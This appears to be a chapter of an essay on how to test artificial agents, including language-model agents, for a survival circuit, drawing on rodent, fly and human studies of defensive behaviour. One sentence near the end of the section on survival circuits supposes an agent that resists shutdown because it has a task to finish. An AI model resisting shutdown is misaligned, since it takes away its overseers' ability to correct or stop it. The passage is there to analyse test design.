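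How much this matters depends on when we say the agent's life began. If it began at deployment, whatever the agent absorbed from those stories counts as innate, and the tester's only error is naming velline as the trigger instead of the seeping gas. If it began before pretraining, the stories are experience, and the tester has mistaken a learned response for an innate one. Deleting every document that contains the word "poison" would not solve the problem, because a story can describe a poisoning without using the word.

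Leakage can also spoil the pairing step. A flashing red light is a poor choice for a neutral cue, since the model's training data probably describes hundreds of them. The tester should first present the cue alone to fresh copies of the agent and discard the cue if any copy reacts.

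## Telling reflexes, fixed reactions, habits and goal-directed avoidance apart

Suppose a simulated creature runs whenever a predator comes into view. It may run because the sight of the predator triggers running, because running has worked before, or because it has calculated that it would otherwise be caught. An observer can't tell these apart by watching it run. The difference matters because the criterion of elicited responses requires behaviour that the trigger itself sets off. A creature that calculates how to escape may be using the same general planning it uses to find food.

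### Six kinds of response

In 2018 LeDoux and the computational neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw sorted defensive behaviour into six types. Three are reactions, which a stimulus elicits, and three are actions, which an animal performs because of the outcome it expects.

| Type | Origin | Computation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Innate | Preprogrammed | Startling at a loud noise |
| Fixed reaction | Innate | Preprogrammed | Freezing |
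| Habit | Learned | Model-free | Avoiding something long after it has stopped being harmful |
| Action–outcome behaviour | Learned from the action's results | Model-based, with a one-step model | Crossing a box because crossing has prevented shocks |
| Implicit deliberation | Worked out without awareness | Model-based, with a richer model | Taking a new route around a possible danger |
| Explicit deliberation | Worked out consciously | Model-based, with a richer model | Feeling afraid of a group of strangers and changing one's route |

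The terms "model-based" and "model-free" come from reinforcement learning. Lloyd and Dayan (2016), in *Safety out of control*, explain that a model-based system learns how its environment works and uses this to predict the outcome of each action. A model-free system stores only a running estimate of how well things tend to turn out, which is quick to look up but changes only with further experience. Preprogrammed responses need no experience at all, which is a great advantage when a single mistake can be fatal.

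Reflexes are faster than fixed reactions and more closely tied to the strength of the stimulus. A rat's startle begins 6 to 10 milliseconds after a loud sound, and a louder sound produces a bigger startle. Freezing, a fixed reaction, starts later and coordinates the whole body. Learned triggers can affect reflexes too. A rat startles more strongly at a noise while it hears a tone that used to accompany a shock.

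Like a fixed reaction, a habit is triggered automatically by a stimulus, but the response can be anything the animal has learned to do, such as pressing a lever. LeDoux and Daw give the example of hand washing, which prevents infection but can become a compulsion that continues whether or not it does any good.

Deliberation lets an animal choose an action it hasn't already tried. Someone who has always escaped danger by running may decide to swim when trapped on a riverbank. LeDoux and Daw give conscious fear a substantial role only in explicit deliberation. Behaviour alone won't show whether a machine deliberates consciously, so a tester can group all three kinds of action together as goal-directed actions.

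Reactions and actions use different pathways in the rat's brain. Both begin in the lateral nucleus of the amygdala, but freezing depends on the central nucleus, while learned avoidance depends on the basal nucleus and its connections to the ventral striatum. Damage to the central nucleus abolishes freezing and improves avoidance. Some rats that had frozen too much to learn the task began to avoid shocks normally after the damage.

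According to LeDoux and Daw, the defensive survival circuit directly controls reactions but only influences actions, through the wider mobilization it starts. This is the main reason to give elicited reactions more weight than actions when looking for a survival circuit in a machine.

### Bolles's short list of defences

Rats can learn only a small set of responses to avoid a shock, and some of these take much more training than others. Early learning theorists had assumed that an animal could learn almost any response that prevented harm.

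In *Species-specific defense reactions and avoidance learning* (1970), the psychologist Robert Bolles proposed that animals have a few innate defences, such as fleeing, freezing and fighting, which he called species-specific defence reactions. He argued that an animal can learn to avoid harm quickly only if the response it uses is one of these. It mostly learns to stop making the responses that don't work. For responses that take longer to learn, Bolles thought the reward was a signal of safety.

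He later argued that avoidance was just flight triggered by a learned cue. LeDoux and Daw think this goes too far. Much of the evidence came from animals trained so heavily that their avoidance had probably become a habit, and habits persist even when they no longer achieve anything. Crossing a box to avoid a shock also looks different from the stereotyped burst of movement in innate flight.

Bolles's idea is still a useful warning about machines. If a creature flees after a single attack, fleeing may already have been its most likely response to anything unpleasant, rather than something it learned quickly. An experimenter could test this by making safety depend on something arbitrary, such as touching a blue tile. If the creature learns to flee in one trial but needs hundreds to learn to touch the tile, it probably had a built-in tendency to flee.

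### How nearness changes the response

An animal can defend itself differently depending on how close the danger is. *The ecology of human fear* (Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues, 2015) describes four stages that Fanselow and Laurie Lester distinguished. An animal in its nest is safe. When it leaves to look for food, it becomes more vigilant, although it hasn't yet detected a predator. Once it detects one, it typically freezes, and when the predator attacks, it flees or fights. A rat in a box some distance from a cat will freeze, or flee if it can. If the box is moved closer, the rat panics and tries to escape or fight.

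Mobbs, Headley and colleagues (2020) connect these stages to the computational terms in *Space, Time, and Fear*. A sudden or close threat leaves time for only a few quick responses, which need no model of the world, while a distant one leaves time to plan. They add that the two forms of control are often intertwined.

Rigoli, Pezzulo and Dolan (2016) built this shift into a computer model in *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour*. One part of the model simulates the available actions and chooses among them, and another always produces the same innate reaction to a given stimulus. The planning part has more influence when the threat is far away or seems controllable.

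In one simulation, a rat sees a red or a black cue and can press a lever, pull a chain or do nothing. Pressing the lever after the red cue always prevents a shock. Pulling the chain is the best option after the black cue, but it prevents the shock only 20 percent of the time. Doing nothing stands for freezing, the innate reaction, and always leads to a shock. The simulated rat learns to press the lever after the red cue. After the black cue, it gets shocked so often that the cue becomes more and more threatening. This makes the rat freeze, which brings more shocks.

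A tester who threatens a machine only from a distance could therefore miss its built-in reactions. The threat should appear at several distances, and the machine should have less time to respond the closer the threat is. The time limit is easy to overlook in a turn-based simulation, where the predator does not move until a language model finishes reasoning, so the model has as much time to plan when the predator is one step away as when it is far off.

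### Devaluing safety

The devaluation test is the standard way to tell a goal-directed action from a habit. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then lets it eat until it is full. If it presses less as soon as it returns to the lever, the food's current value was guiding it. If it keeps pressing, the behaviour looks like a habit. The experimenter usually gives no food during the test, because a rat that received unwanted food after each press could learn from that to stop.

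This test is harder to apply to avoidance because the outcome of successful avoidance is that nothing happens. In 2018, LeDoux and Daw noted that there was not yet any evidence from devaluation tests of avoidance.

*Devaluation of response-produced safety signals reveals circuits for goal-directed versus habitual avoidance* (Sears, Andrade and colleagues, 2024) describes a way around the problem. Rats learned to prevent a shock by crossing to the other side of a box when they heard a warning. Each successful crossing produced a second signal, such as a tone, which came to mean safety. *Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans* reports that people also learn to avoid things to get such signals.

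Sears and colleagues then took some of the rats to a different chamber and paired the safety tone with shocks. Other rats received the same tones and shocks at separate times, so for them the tone kept its value. Back in the original box, all the rats heard the warning 15 times, with no safety tones or shocks from which they could learn anything new. Among moderately trained males, those that had received the tone paired with shocks crossed much less than those that had received the two separately, and froze more. Males with much more training crossed as often as before, which suggests that their avoidance had become a habit.

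Females kept crossing regardless of how much training they had received. Further tests suggested that they had learned the tone was dangerous, but that this learning didn't carry over to the original box, where the experimenters tested them. Overtrained females froze 53 percent of the time when they heard the tone in the chamber where it had been paired with shocks, but only 5 percent of the time in the original box. This would explain why they kept crossing without assuming that females form habits sooner.

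The same mistake is possible with machines. A language-model agent may keep fleeing because it overlooked the announcement that the predator is harmless, or because it suspects a trick. The tester should check, in the setting of the test, that the agent has noticed and accepted the change. For example, the tester could give another copy of the agent the same information and ask it to predict what will happen to an agent that gets caught.

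*Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance* describes a test in which rats pressed a lever to avoid shocks. The experimenters changed the value of the safety signal by pairing it with morphine. While the signal was absent, these rats pressed at the same rate as a control group. The rates differed only when pressing produced the signal again, so that the rats could experience its new value. This is the expected behavior of a model-free learner.

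Habits and goal-directed actions can also coexist. Sears and colleagues temporarily suppressed activity in parts of the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in selecting actions. Suppressing the dorsomedial part reduced avoidance in moderately trained males. Suppressing the dorsolateral part in overtrained males had no visible effect unless the safety tone had also lost its value. Presumably the goal-directed system took over when the habit system was suppressed, and the animals kept crossing as long as the tone meant safety.

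A system can therefore register a change and still fail to act on it. *Distinct cortico-striatal compartments drive competition between adaptive and automatized behavior* found this in a simulated brain circuit. Just after the experimenters changed what an action led to, the goal-directed part of the circuit had updated its values, but older links between stimulus and response still drove behaviour. So an agent that correctly says the predator is harmless and then runs away from it isn't necessarily confused.

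### Breaking and reversing the link

Goal-directed behaviour depends on both the value of the outcome and the belief that the action brings it about. An experimenter can therefore keep the outcome's value the same but stop the outcome from depending on the action, for example by delivering food just as often whether or not a rat presses a lever, which makes pressing pointless. Sears and colleagues adapted this test to avoidance by playing the safety signal at times unrelated to the rats' crossings. Their results suggest that both sexes had been crossing partly to obtain the signal, including the females whose behaviour had not changed in the devaluation test.

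A stricter version reverses the link, so that the response produces what it normally prevents. Rigoli and colleagues cite experiments in which pigeons that had learned to associate a light with food kept pecking at the light even when they received food only for not pecking.

In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) tested 40 hungry chicks in a straight alley with a food cup that moved when they moved. For half of the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far, so a step toward the cup left it one step farther away, while walking away let the cup catch up. For the others, the cup moved only half as far as the chick, so they could reach it by walking farther than usual.

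Within each half, the cup moved alone for some chicks and together with their visible surroundings for others. Over ten days of testing, the chicks that needed to walk away reached the food in 35 percent of trials when only the cup moved and in 22 percent when the surroundings moved too. The other chicks reached it in 99 and 94 percent of trials, respectively. Most of the chicks that needed to walk away chased the cup down the alley. When Hershberger switched off the apparatus at the end, they reached the food almost every time.

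One chick solved the problem by turning to face the wall, keeping its head up and stepping sideways until it saw a piece of glitter tape above the cup. Then it lowered its head and ate. It succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials, although it too chased the cup away if it looked down at the wrong moment.

The experiment is about approaching food, not avoiding danger, and it doesn't show that the chicks had no goal. Some pretended to lose interest in the cup and then suddenly lunged at it. Hershberger concluded that a chick can choose what to approach, but that its leg movements then follow automatically from what it sees. So an agent may fail a reversal test because it can't adjust how it pursues a goal, even if it can choose the goal.

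Reversal in defence would mean that running away attracts the predator and staying still makes it leave. An agent that learns from consequences should gradually stop running. If the predator triggers running directly, each capture may make the predator more frightening and the agent more likely to run. Rigoli and colleagues cite evidence that repeated shocks can make rats freeze more. Punishment normally makes a response less common, so a response that increases when punished is probably an elicited reaction.

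### A panther and an invisible shield

People can be tested in much more elaborate situations than rats. In *Functional sophistication in human escape* (Sporrer, Brookes and colleagues, 2023), 29 people in one experiment and 30 in another picked fruit in virtual reality while threats including a bear, a dog and a rolling rock came toward them. Participants could walk around a real space of 5 by 10 metres, and a shelter stood 5 metres behind the fruit bush. Depending on the trial, they had about 1.5 or 5 seconds to start their escape.

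People adapted their escapes to the threat instead of following a fixed pattern. They ran faster from fast animals than from slow ones, and they waited longer before moving out of the way of the rock, which couldn't chase them. When a fast animal turned aside, many people who had started for the shelter didn't go all the way.

The second experiment included the devaluation test. Participants first learned that an invisible shield around them would stop any object, which made the shelter unnecessary. They then faced a panther, which they hadn't met earlier in the experiment. On the first encounter, 3.3 percent escaped to the shelter when they had the shield, compared with 80 percent when they didn't. Because this was their first panther attack inside the shield, they couldn't have learned from earlier ones that it was safe to stay.

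Other defensive behaviour partly persisted. In the first 1.5 seconds after the panther appeared, shielded participants moved their heads at 45 degrees per second as they looked around, compared with 26 when no threat appeared. They also picked 0.8 pieces of fruit per second instead of 1.1. Sporrer and colleagues conclude that different mechanisms probably control escape and these faster responses.

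This is plausible, but the shield removed only the benefit of reaching the shelter. Watching the panther could still be useful, if only to check that the shield was working, and people pick less fruit while they are watching. A stricter test would also have removed any benefit of watching.

In a further test, Sporrer and colleagues made it fatal for participants to turn their heads toward the panther. They told participants that a certain movement would kill them, but not which one. Deaths from this cause fell from 90 percent in the first trial to 18.5 percent in the seventh. Looking at a threat is therefore not a rigid reflex in humans, although people don't give it up immediately.

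In another part of the experiment, participants learned that raising both hands would stop certain panthers. None of them ran to the shelter on their first encounter with one, compared with 86.7 percent when this defence wasn't available. Bolles would not have counted raising both hands as an innate human defence against panthers. Later, with no shelter in sight and no instructions, about a quarter of the participants tried raising their hands again.

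These results also complicate the claim that close threats make behaviour rigid, because the participants took the shield into account even with 1.5 seconds to act. Sporrer and colleagues suggest that people might use simpler responses if they had less time. So a tester who finds only planning at one distance should try a shorter distance before concluding that an agent has no built-in reactions.

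### Three agents and a predator

An invented example with numbers makes the tests easier to compare. Three artificial agents feed in a field that a predator visits. An agent that stays when the predator appears gains 2 units of food but has a 0.5 chance of being caught and losing 10. Staying is therefore worth 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −3 on average. Fleeing always uses 1 unit of energy, so it is worth −1 and is the better choice.

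All three agents flee, but for different reasons. The planner calculates the values of staying and fleeing from what it knows about the field. The cached learner has stored these values from experience, −3 for staying and −1 for fleeing, and picks the action with the higher value, except that it tries staying 5 percent of the time. The third agent has a fixed reaction: the sight of the predator triggers fleeing.

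The experimenter now makes capture harmless, so staying is worth 2. If the planner learns this, it recalculates and stays the next time the predator appears.

The cached learner has to find out for itself. After each experience of an action, it moves the stored value 20 percent of the way toward the result it has just obtained:

new value = old value + 0.2 × (result − old value)

The first time the learner stays, its value for staying rises from −3 to −3 + 0.2 × (2 + 3) = −2. The second time it rises to −1.2, and the third time to −0.56. This is better than −1, so from then on the learner prefers to stay. But until then it tries staying in only one trial out of 20, so staying three times takes about 60 trials on average.

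A cached learner that never tried staying would flee for ever. Lloyd and Dayan describe the same problem in animals. An animal that believes it can't remove a threat may never discover that it can. An experimenter can get around this by blocking the exit. After three trials in which it has to stay, the cached learner will remain in the field even when the exit is open, whereas the agent with the fixed reaction will still flee.

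The experimenter can instead break the link between fleeing and safety by making capture equally likely whether the agent flees or stays. The penalty for capture is still 10, so staying is worth −3 as before, but fleeing is now worth −1 − 5 = −6. If each trial gives the average result, the learner's value for fleeing falls from −1 to −2, then −2.8, then −3.44, which is below the value of staying. The learner reaches this point in only about three trials because it flees almost every time.

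Finally, suppose that fleeing always leads to capture and staying is always safe. Each escape attempt now results in −11. The learner's value for fleeing falls to −3 after one attempt and −4.6 after two, and the learner then prefers to stay.

| Agent | Capture becomes harmless | Capture is equally likely either way | Fleeing causes capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, told of the change | Stays at once | Stays at once | Stays at once |
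| Cached learner | Stays after about 60 trials | Stays after about 3 trials | Stays after 2 trials |
| Fixed reaction | Always flees | Always flees | Always flees |

The cached learner looks almost as rigid as the fixed reaction when capture becomes harmless, but it adapts quickly when fleeing stops working. This is because it learns only about actions it performs. Fleeing still carries a penalty of 1 after capture becomes harmless, so a learner that keeps fleeing gets no evidence of the change. Devaluation is therefore a good test for identifying the planner, and reversal is a good test for distinguishing the cached learner from the fixed reaction.

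The last row assumes an innate trigger. If the agent had learned to fear the predator, its reaction might fade once capture stopped hurting, even though the agent never considered what fleeing achieves. So a reaction that disappears after devaluation is not always goal-directed, which is another reason to run the reversal test.

### What the results imply for a survival circuit

If an agent keeps fleeing through all three changes, even though it has registered them, the predator is probably eliciting the response. That counts toward the criterion of elicited responses, provided that fleeing normally helps the agent survive. The response may look foolish during the test, as freezing does in a rat that is shocked for freezing, but a built-in defence only has to suit the conditions it was built for.

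A habit is a less clear case. LeDoux describes the responses of survival circuits as hard-wired, and a habit acquired during an animal's life is not. Suppose a network learns to flee by trial and error, and its developers then freeze the weights and put it into a robot. If the robot can't learn in any other way, it will behave in every test like the agent with the fixed reaction. As with innate triggers, the score then depends on when the robot's life is taken to begin. Fleeing counts as built in if that was at deployment, and otherwise it is a habit that the robot can no longer unlearn.

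An agent that stops fleeing as soon as it learns that capture is harmless has shown that it can anticipate harm and choose accordingly. This isn't evidence of a survival circuit, because a general-purpose planner would avoid any other bad outcome in the same way. An agent that resists shutdown only because it has a task to finish could pass this devaluation test through general planning alone.

Flexible avoidance isn't evidence against a survival circuit either. The participants who ignored the panther from inside their shields presumably still had the defence circuits that humans share with other mammals. The bodily adjustments that LeDoux attributes to these circuits may continue when escape has become unnecessary, so a tester should record more than whether the agent flees. If a simulated creature stays in the field but stops eating and keeps turning toward the harmless predator, something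 in it may still be reacting to the threat. If it feeds as it did before the predator arrived, even when the predator is close and there is little time to plan, the planner alone probably produced its earlier escapes.

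## Testing for a state that mobilizes the whole system

Suppose a simulated creature keeps ignoring its food after a predator has left. The predator is no longer there to cause this behavior, so either something inside the creature has changed or its surroundings still carry a trace of the danger. LeDoux calls the internal change in animals a global organismic state. Two of the six criteria, global mobilization and action readiness, are about this state.

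### What the state consists of

According to LeDoux, this state combines activity in the survival circuit, activity in the brain's motivational systems, and a general arousal of brain and body. In defence, arousal begins when the central nucleus of the amygdala activates cells that release norepinephrine, dopamine and similar chemicals across much of the brain. These chemicals mostly change how strongly neurons respond to other signals, and have the greatest effect on neurons that are already active. Hormones such as cortisol act more slowly and can prolong the state.

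Arousal also makes sensory areas more responsive, which should help the animal attend to the threat. *Threat gates visual aversion via theta activity in Tachykinergic neurons* mentions an example in fish, in which a startling sound strengthens the fish's startle response to a looming shape. The animal recalls relevant memories and forms new ones, some of them within the defence circuit. It can also learn new actions, even if the only reward is that a threatening tone stops. The animal also suppresses other activities. For instance, parts of the medial amygdala that process threatening odours suppress the hypothalamic circuits for reproduction. The episode essentially ends when the animal reaches safety or, if it was hungry, eats.

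LeDoux relates this to an older idea, the central motive state, which Clifford Morgan proposed in 1943. Morgan thought the brain entered a state that outlasted whatever had started it and prepared the animal for some stimuli and actions more than others. He doubted that hunger, for example, was just a set of sensations from the stomach. Donald Hebb suggested that brain activity could last in this way because neurons connected in loops can keep exciting one another after the stimulus has ended. Dalbir Bindra later argued that internal factors such as hormones and external ones such as the sight of food both contribute to the state.

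The psychologist Nico Frijda applied a similar idea to human emotions in 1986. On his account, a frightened person is ready to get away before deciding how, and this readiness tends to interrupt whatever the person was doing. The criterion of action readiness takes its name from Frijda's work, and Scarantino's concept of a prioritized impulse develops the same idea. Readiness is only one part of the state LeDoux describes, which also changes what the animal remembers and learns.

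### Measuring readiness by transfer

Experimenters can measure readiness with a procedure called Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer, which has three stages:

1. A rat learns that a tone predicts food. It has no lever yet.
2. The rat learns to press a lever for food, without the tone.
3. The rat has the lever but gets no food, and the experimenter plays the tone from time to time. Transfer is the difference between the rate of pressing during the tone and the rate without it.

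The tone and the lever never occurred together in training, so the rat can't have formed a habit of pressing when it hears the tone. If the tone makes it press more, the most likely link is the food that both predict. A shock signal has opposite effects on food-seeking and learned avoidance. General excitement or sluggishness can't explain this, since each would change both behaviors in the same direction.

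A machine version of the test needs two rooms. In one, the agent learns that a blue light comes before a predator. In the other, it learns that one lever shuts a door to keep predators out and a second lever delivers food. The tester then switches on the light in the second room, with no predator present. If the light increases readiness for defence, the agent should use the door lever more and the food lever less.

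A planner would do the same, because it can work out that the light means a predator and that the door keeps predators out. The tester should therefore repeat the test after the agent has learned that the predator is harmless. The agent also needs more than one learned defence, such as climbing a ladder or sounding an alarm. If the light affects only the door lever, the agent does not fully meet the criterion of action readiness.

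### Four marks of an internal state

The Caltech neuroscientists David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs have proposed general features of emotional states that researchers can look for without knowing whether an animal feels anything. The press release *Study reveals fruit flies exhibit the building blocks of emotion* (Caltech, 2015) explains them with the example of a gunshot. The sound is unpleasant (valence), and it changes your behaviour for several minutes (persistence). Ten shots frighten you more than one (scalability). The fear also carries over to other situations, distracting you from lunch and making you jump when a car backfires (generalization).

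Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, derives the list partly by asking what an engineer would have to build. Reflexes are too rigid for many dangers and deliberate planning is too slow, so an animal needs an intermediate system in which many inputs produce one internal state, and that state can produce many responses. A tiger and a person with a gun can both cause fear, and a frightened person may hide, run or fight.

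Some of the marks are more useful than others for testing machines. Adolphs thinks that even reflexes have valence, since they make an animal approach or withdraw. A response that grows with the strength of the present stimulus also proves little, because a rat's startle grows with the loudness of the noise, although Adolphs says that reflexes are all-or-none. A response that grows with the number of earlier stimuli is more informative, because the system must have kept some record of them. Persistence isn't enough either, since Adolphs describes the courtship displays of birds as persistent but otherwise closer to reflexes, with specific triggers and little variety.

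Adolphs and LeDoux also differ on which states to include. Adolphs doesn't count hunger or thirst as emotions, because they aren't about anything in the environment, but LeDoux counts both as global states.

### Shadows over a fruit fly

In *Behavioral responses to a repetitive visual threat stimulus express a persistent state*, Gibson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) tested for the marks of such a state by repeatedly passing a shadow over fruit flies in an enclosed arena. The flies walked faster and hopped more as the shadows continued, and they occasionally froze. The shadows also drove hungry flies off their food. These flies didn't return immediately, and they stayed away longer when more shadows had passed.

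Gibson and colleagues could model these responses with a leaky integrator, a quantity that each stimulus raises and that then drains away. A simple version with invented numbers shows how it works. Let each shadow add 1 to the state, and let 90 percent of the state survive each step:

new state = 0.9 × old state + 1 if a shadow passes

Without further shadows, the state halves when 0.9^*n* = 0.5, so its half-life is ln 0.5 / ln 0.9, or about 6.6 steps. Suppose the fly returns to its food once the state is below 0.5, and compare it with a fly whose state depends only on the present input.

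| Shadows on consecutive steps | State after the last shadow | Return with the leaky state | Return without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Step 7 | Step 1 |
| 3 | 2.71 | Step 17 | Step 1 |
| 5 | 4.10 | Step 20 | Step 1 |

The fly without memory could respond more strongly to a darker shadow, but the number of shadows doesn't affect when it returns. Each extra shadow delays the leaky fly's return by less than the one before. Its state can never rise above 10, so it always returns within 29 steps.

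A programmer could build this leaky state with a single variable whose only effect is to keep the fly off its food. Persistence and scalability are therefore easy to program, and neither shows that the whole system has been mobilized. A change in how the animal handles something unrelated to the threat would be better evidence.

In *State-dependent judgement bias in Drosophila*, Deakin, Mendl and colleagues (2018) trained flies to approach one odour, paired with sugar, and avoid another, paired with shock. They then shook some of the flies and offered all of them a choice between plain air and an equal mixture of the two odours. The shaken flies were less likely to approach the mixture than the undisturbed flies, although shaking had played no part in their training.

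More recent work shows that it can be hard to tell which state a fly is in. Lueningschroer-Wang, Derksen and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, tracked single flies in arenas 1 centimetre across. After being shaken, flies walked more and kept closer to the wall, but both measures were back to normal 30 minutes later. The two measures do not always change together, since a second set of electric shocks, a day after the first, again made flies keep to the wall but no longer made them walk more.

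Starvation and social isolation also increased wall-following. So a tester who saw only a fly following the wall couldn't tell whether its defence system was active or it had gone without food. LeDoux says that global states include components specific to one survival circuit, and wall-following is too general a measure to detect them.

### After the rat has gone

Kennedy, Kunwar and colleagues (2020), in *Stimulus-specific hypothalamic encoding of a persistent defensive state*, looked for brain activity that keeps a defensive state going. They recorded from neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus of male mice. Mice need these neurons to defend themselves against predators. When an experimenter held an anaesthetized rat near a mouse for 10 seconds, the neurons quickly became active and stayed active for more than a minute after the rat was removed. The activity decayed with a time constant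 of 26.7 seconds, halving about every 18.5 seconds. A toy rat had a weaker and shorter effect.

In a second experiment, each mouse had ten minutes to get used to an open arena before a caged, awake rat appeared above it for 15 seconds. For minutes afterward the mice stayed near the walls, a common sign of anxiety in rodents. Kennedy and colleagues used light to silence the neurons for three minutes. When the silencing began just before the rat appeared, the mice didn't stay near the walls. When it began after the rat had left, they did at first but returned to normal sooner than the control animals. The second result matters more because the silencing came too late to stop the mice from detecting the rat.

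The neurons can stay active without a lingering smell of rat. Mice that entered the arena only after the rat's visit didn't keep to the walls, so odour in the arena wasn't the cause. To test whether traces of odour in a mouse's nose were responsible, Kennedy and colleagues played ultrasonic sweeps similar to a rat's distress calls, which leave nothing to smell. These also produced persistent activity.

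When the experimenters prevented the neurons from releasing their transmitter, activity rose as high as before but faded faster. This suggests that the neurons help keep one another active, much as Hebb had imagined. In computer simulations, loops of neurons exciting one another, combined with slow chemical signals, best matched the recordings. The activity also differed from one threat to another, and a decoder could identify the stimulus for tens of seconds, so a single quantity that decays over time is too simple a model of the mouse's state.

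### Thirst across the brain

In 2012 LeDoux blamed the poor understanding of global states partly on a lack of methods for recording in detail across the whole brain. Allen, Chen and colleagues (2019) came much closer to such a recording in *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics*. They recorded 23,881 neurons in 34 brain regions of 21 mice. Each session covered only about 255 neurons, so they combined 87 sessions to get a picture of the whole brain.

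Thirsty mice smelled one of two odours. Licking a spout produced water after the first odour but not after the second. The first odour set off a wave of activity that began in olfactory regions within about 150 milliseconds and reached every recorded region within about 300. The mice didn't start licking until 860 milliseconds after the odour began, so licking can't have caused the activity to spread. Once the mice had drunk enough, the same odour caused only a brief response and they stopped licking.

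Between trials, before any odour arrived, activity in 35 percent of the neurons also differed depending on whether the mouse was thirsty. The mice always went from thirsty to full during a session, so fatigue or the passage of time could have caused this difference. To test whether thirst was responsible, Allen and colleagues stimulated thirst-sensing neurons in the hypothalamus of mice that had finished drinking. The mice began licking for water again, and activity across the brain returned to the pattern seen in thirst.

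As the mice became full, 3,811 of these neurons fired more and 4,584 fired less. Averaging over the whole brain would have hidden much of this change. A mobilized machine may not be more active overall either, since some processes should speed up while others slow down.

### The test for a machine

The procedure has four steps.

1. Measure how the agent normally behaves.
2. Expose one group of copies to the threat and a second group to a harmless object that is just as new and conspicuous, like the toy rat. A third group sees nothing.
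3. Remove the threat and undo its side effects. If the agent used up energy or lost its place while escaping, restore both. Otherwise it may eat more simply because fleeing made it hungry.
4. Save the agent's complete state at this moment and start many copies from it. Give each copy only one of the tests below, after a delay of, say, 1, 5, 10 or 20 steps.

A tester can run each test on a separate copy of a machine, starting from the same saved state, which is impossible with animals. A mouse that has just taken an attention test is no longer in quite the same state for a learning test.

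| Test | Expected if the agent is mobilized for defence | Expected if it has merely slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task: sorting blocks by colour | Works more slowly or abandons the task | Works more slowly |
| Rival goal: leaving shelter for food | Leaves only for a larger amount | Leaves for the usual amount but takes longer |
| Attention: spotting faint signs of predators and of food | Better at predators, worse at food | Worse at both |
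| Learning: one new cue for danger, another for food | Learns the danger cue in fewer trials | Needs more trials for both |
| Readiness: the transfer test | Uses several defences more and seeks food less | Does less of everything |

Measuring an effect after different delays shows how long the state lasts. If the effect falls from 0.8 after one step to 0.4 after 7.6 steps, its half-life is about 6.6 steps, as in the leaky fly. Repeating the threat before removing it shows whether the effects also build up.

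If the tester can find the variable that seems to carry the state, they can intervene on it in two ways. Resetting it after the threat has gone should end the defensive behaviour early, as silencing did in the mice. Setting it to its threat level without a threat should produce the behaviour, as stimulation brought back the effects of thirst.

### Results that only look like mobilization

A machine may still be receiving information about the threat. A robot's camera might show the predator in the distance, or a door the agent shut during the attack might still be closed. The control for odour in the mouse experiment works here too. An experimenter can place a fresh copy of the agent in the scene after the threat has gone. If the copy also behaves defensively, the scene still contains a trace of the threat.

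An overheated processor or a weak battery can slow everything an agent does. This general slowing also suppresses feeding and unrelated work, so the first two tests in the table may not distinguish it from mobilization. The other three can, because they include something a mobilized agent should do better or more often.

Activities may also interfere with each other because they share a bottleneck. Suppose a robot can analyse only one object at a time. It can't look for food while it analyses a predator, or while it analyses a cloud. The tester should therefore include a harmless task that demands just as much processing as the predator, such as counting birds. If counting birds interferes with feeding as much as the predator does, the interference isn't specific to defence. Interference from a bottleneck should also end as soon as the processing stops, whereas interference from a persistent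 state should continue.

Ordinary planning can also produce gradual decay. A planner might assign a hidden predator a 10 percent chance of leaving at each step. Its estimate of the probability that the predator is still nearby is then multiplied by 0.9 each time, like the leaky state, and its caution falls with it. To distinguish the two, the tester can give the agent conclusive evidence that the predator is gone, which immediately reduces a planner's estimate to zero. If the agent accepts the evidence but its attention and feeding recover only gradually, something besides the estimate is affecting them. An immediate recovery is harder to interpret, because reaching safety may also end a genuine global state.

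### An agent that rereads its context

A language-model agent normally works with fixed weights and has access to its whole context at every step, including what it has written. If it read 20 steps ago that a wolf had entered the clearing, that sentence is still in its context. The tester therefore hasn't removed the stimulus, just as if the rat had been left above the arena.

To take the wolf away, the tester has to do three things:

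1. Replace the sentence with a neutral one of the same length, such as a remark about the weather, so that the rest of the text keeps its position.
2. Replace everything that came from it, including the agent's reasoning about the wolf, its plan to hide, and any notes it saved in files.
3. Make the model process the edited text from the beginning. Models usually store intermediate results for text they have already read, and the results for later passages can carry information about the wolf even after the sentence is gone.

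After a complete removal, this agent is identical to one that never met a wolf, so it must behave the same way, apart from random variation in its output. Without its text, the agent is like the fly without memory, so complete removal mainly checks that the tester has found every trace.

Removing only part of the text is more informative. The tester can delete the wolf but leave a later note in which the agent tells itself to stay hidden. If the agent still ignores food, the note carries the effect from one step to the next. Whether the note counts as part of the agent's own state depends on which unit's survival is in question. If that unit is the conversation, the text is part of the system.

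The tester can also keep the wolf in the text and add that a ranger has caught it. The agent can still report what happened but no longer has a reason to be cautious. If it accepts that the wolf has been caught but still notices signs of danger more readily than signs of food, the wolf is affecting more than the agent's plans. However, the word "wolf" might have this effect in any text, so the tester should also give other copies of the agent the same sentence in a story to proofread. If the story changes their foraging just as much, the effect doesn't depend on the agent being in danger.

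Asking the agent whether it is afraid can't replace these tests. Adolphs compares language models to S.M., a patient without an amygdala who could describe what frightens people and how they act when afraid, but who showed little sign of a fear state herself. Adolphs thinks she had the concept of fear, just as a language model would. A model could likewise have an internal pattern that represents fear but doesn't mobilize the rest of the system.

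Persistence should be recorded separately from the score for global mobilization. An agent might drop its other work and look only for danger while a threat is present, then return to normal as soon as the threat disappears. That agent would meet the criterion as the scoring table defines it, even though it has no state that outlasts the threat.

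## Deciding whether the circuit must have a location

Kennedy and colleagues could cut short a mouse's defensive state because they knew which neurons to silence. A machine may have no comparable set of parts to switch off. A simulated creature could flee from predators because of one component, many components working together, or the way its whole controller is tuned. The criterion of an identifiable circuit requires some organization that connects detecting to responding, but it doesn't yet specify how compact that organization has to be or what would count as failing to find it.

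### Three positions

The first position is that a survival circuit is a localized mechanism that an experimenter could in principle point to. LeDoux's account of freezing encourages this reading because it traces a path from one small cell group to the next. The second position is that the mechanism's parts may be scattered through the system and may also do other work. Barrett and Finlay propose roughly this for brains.

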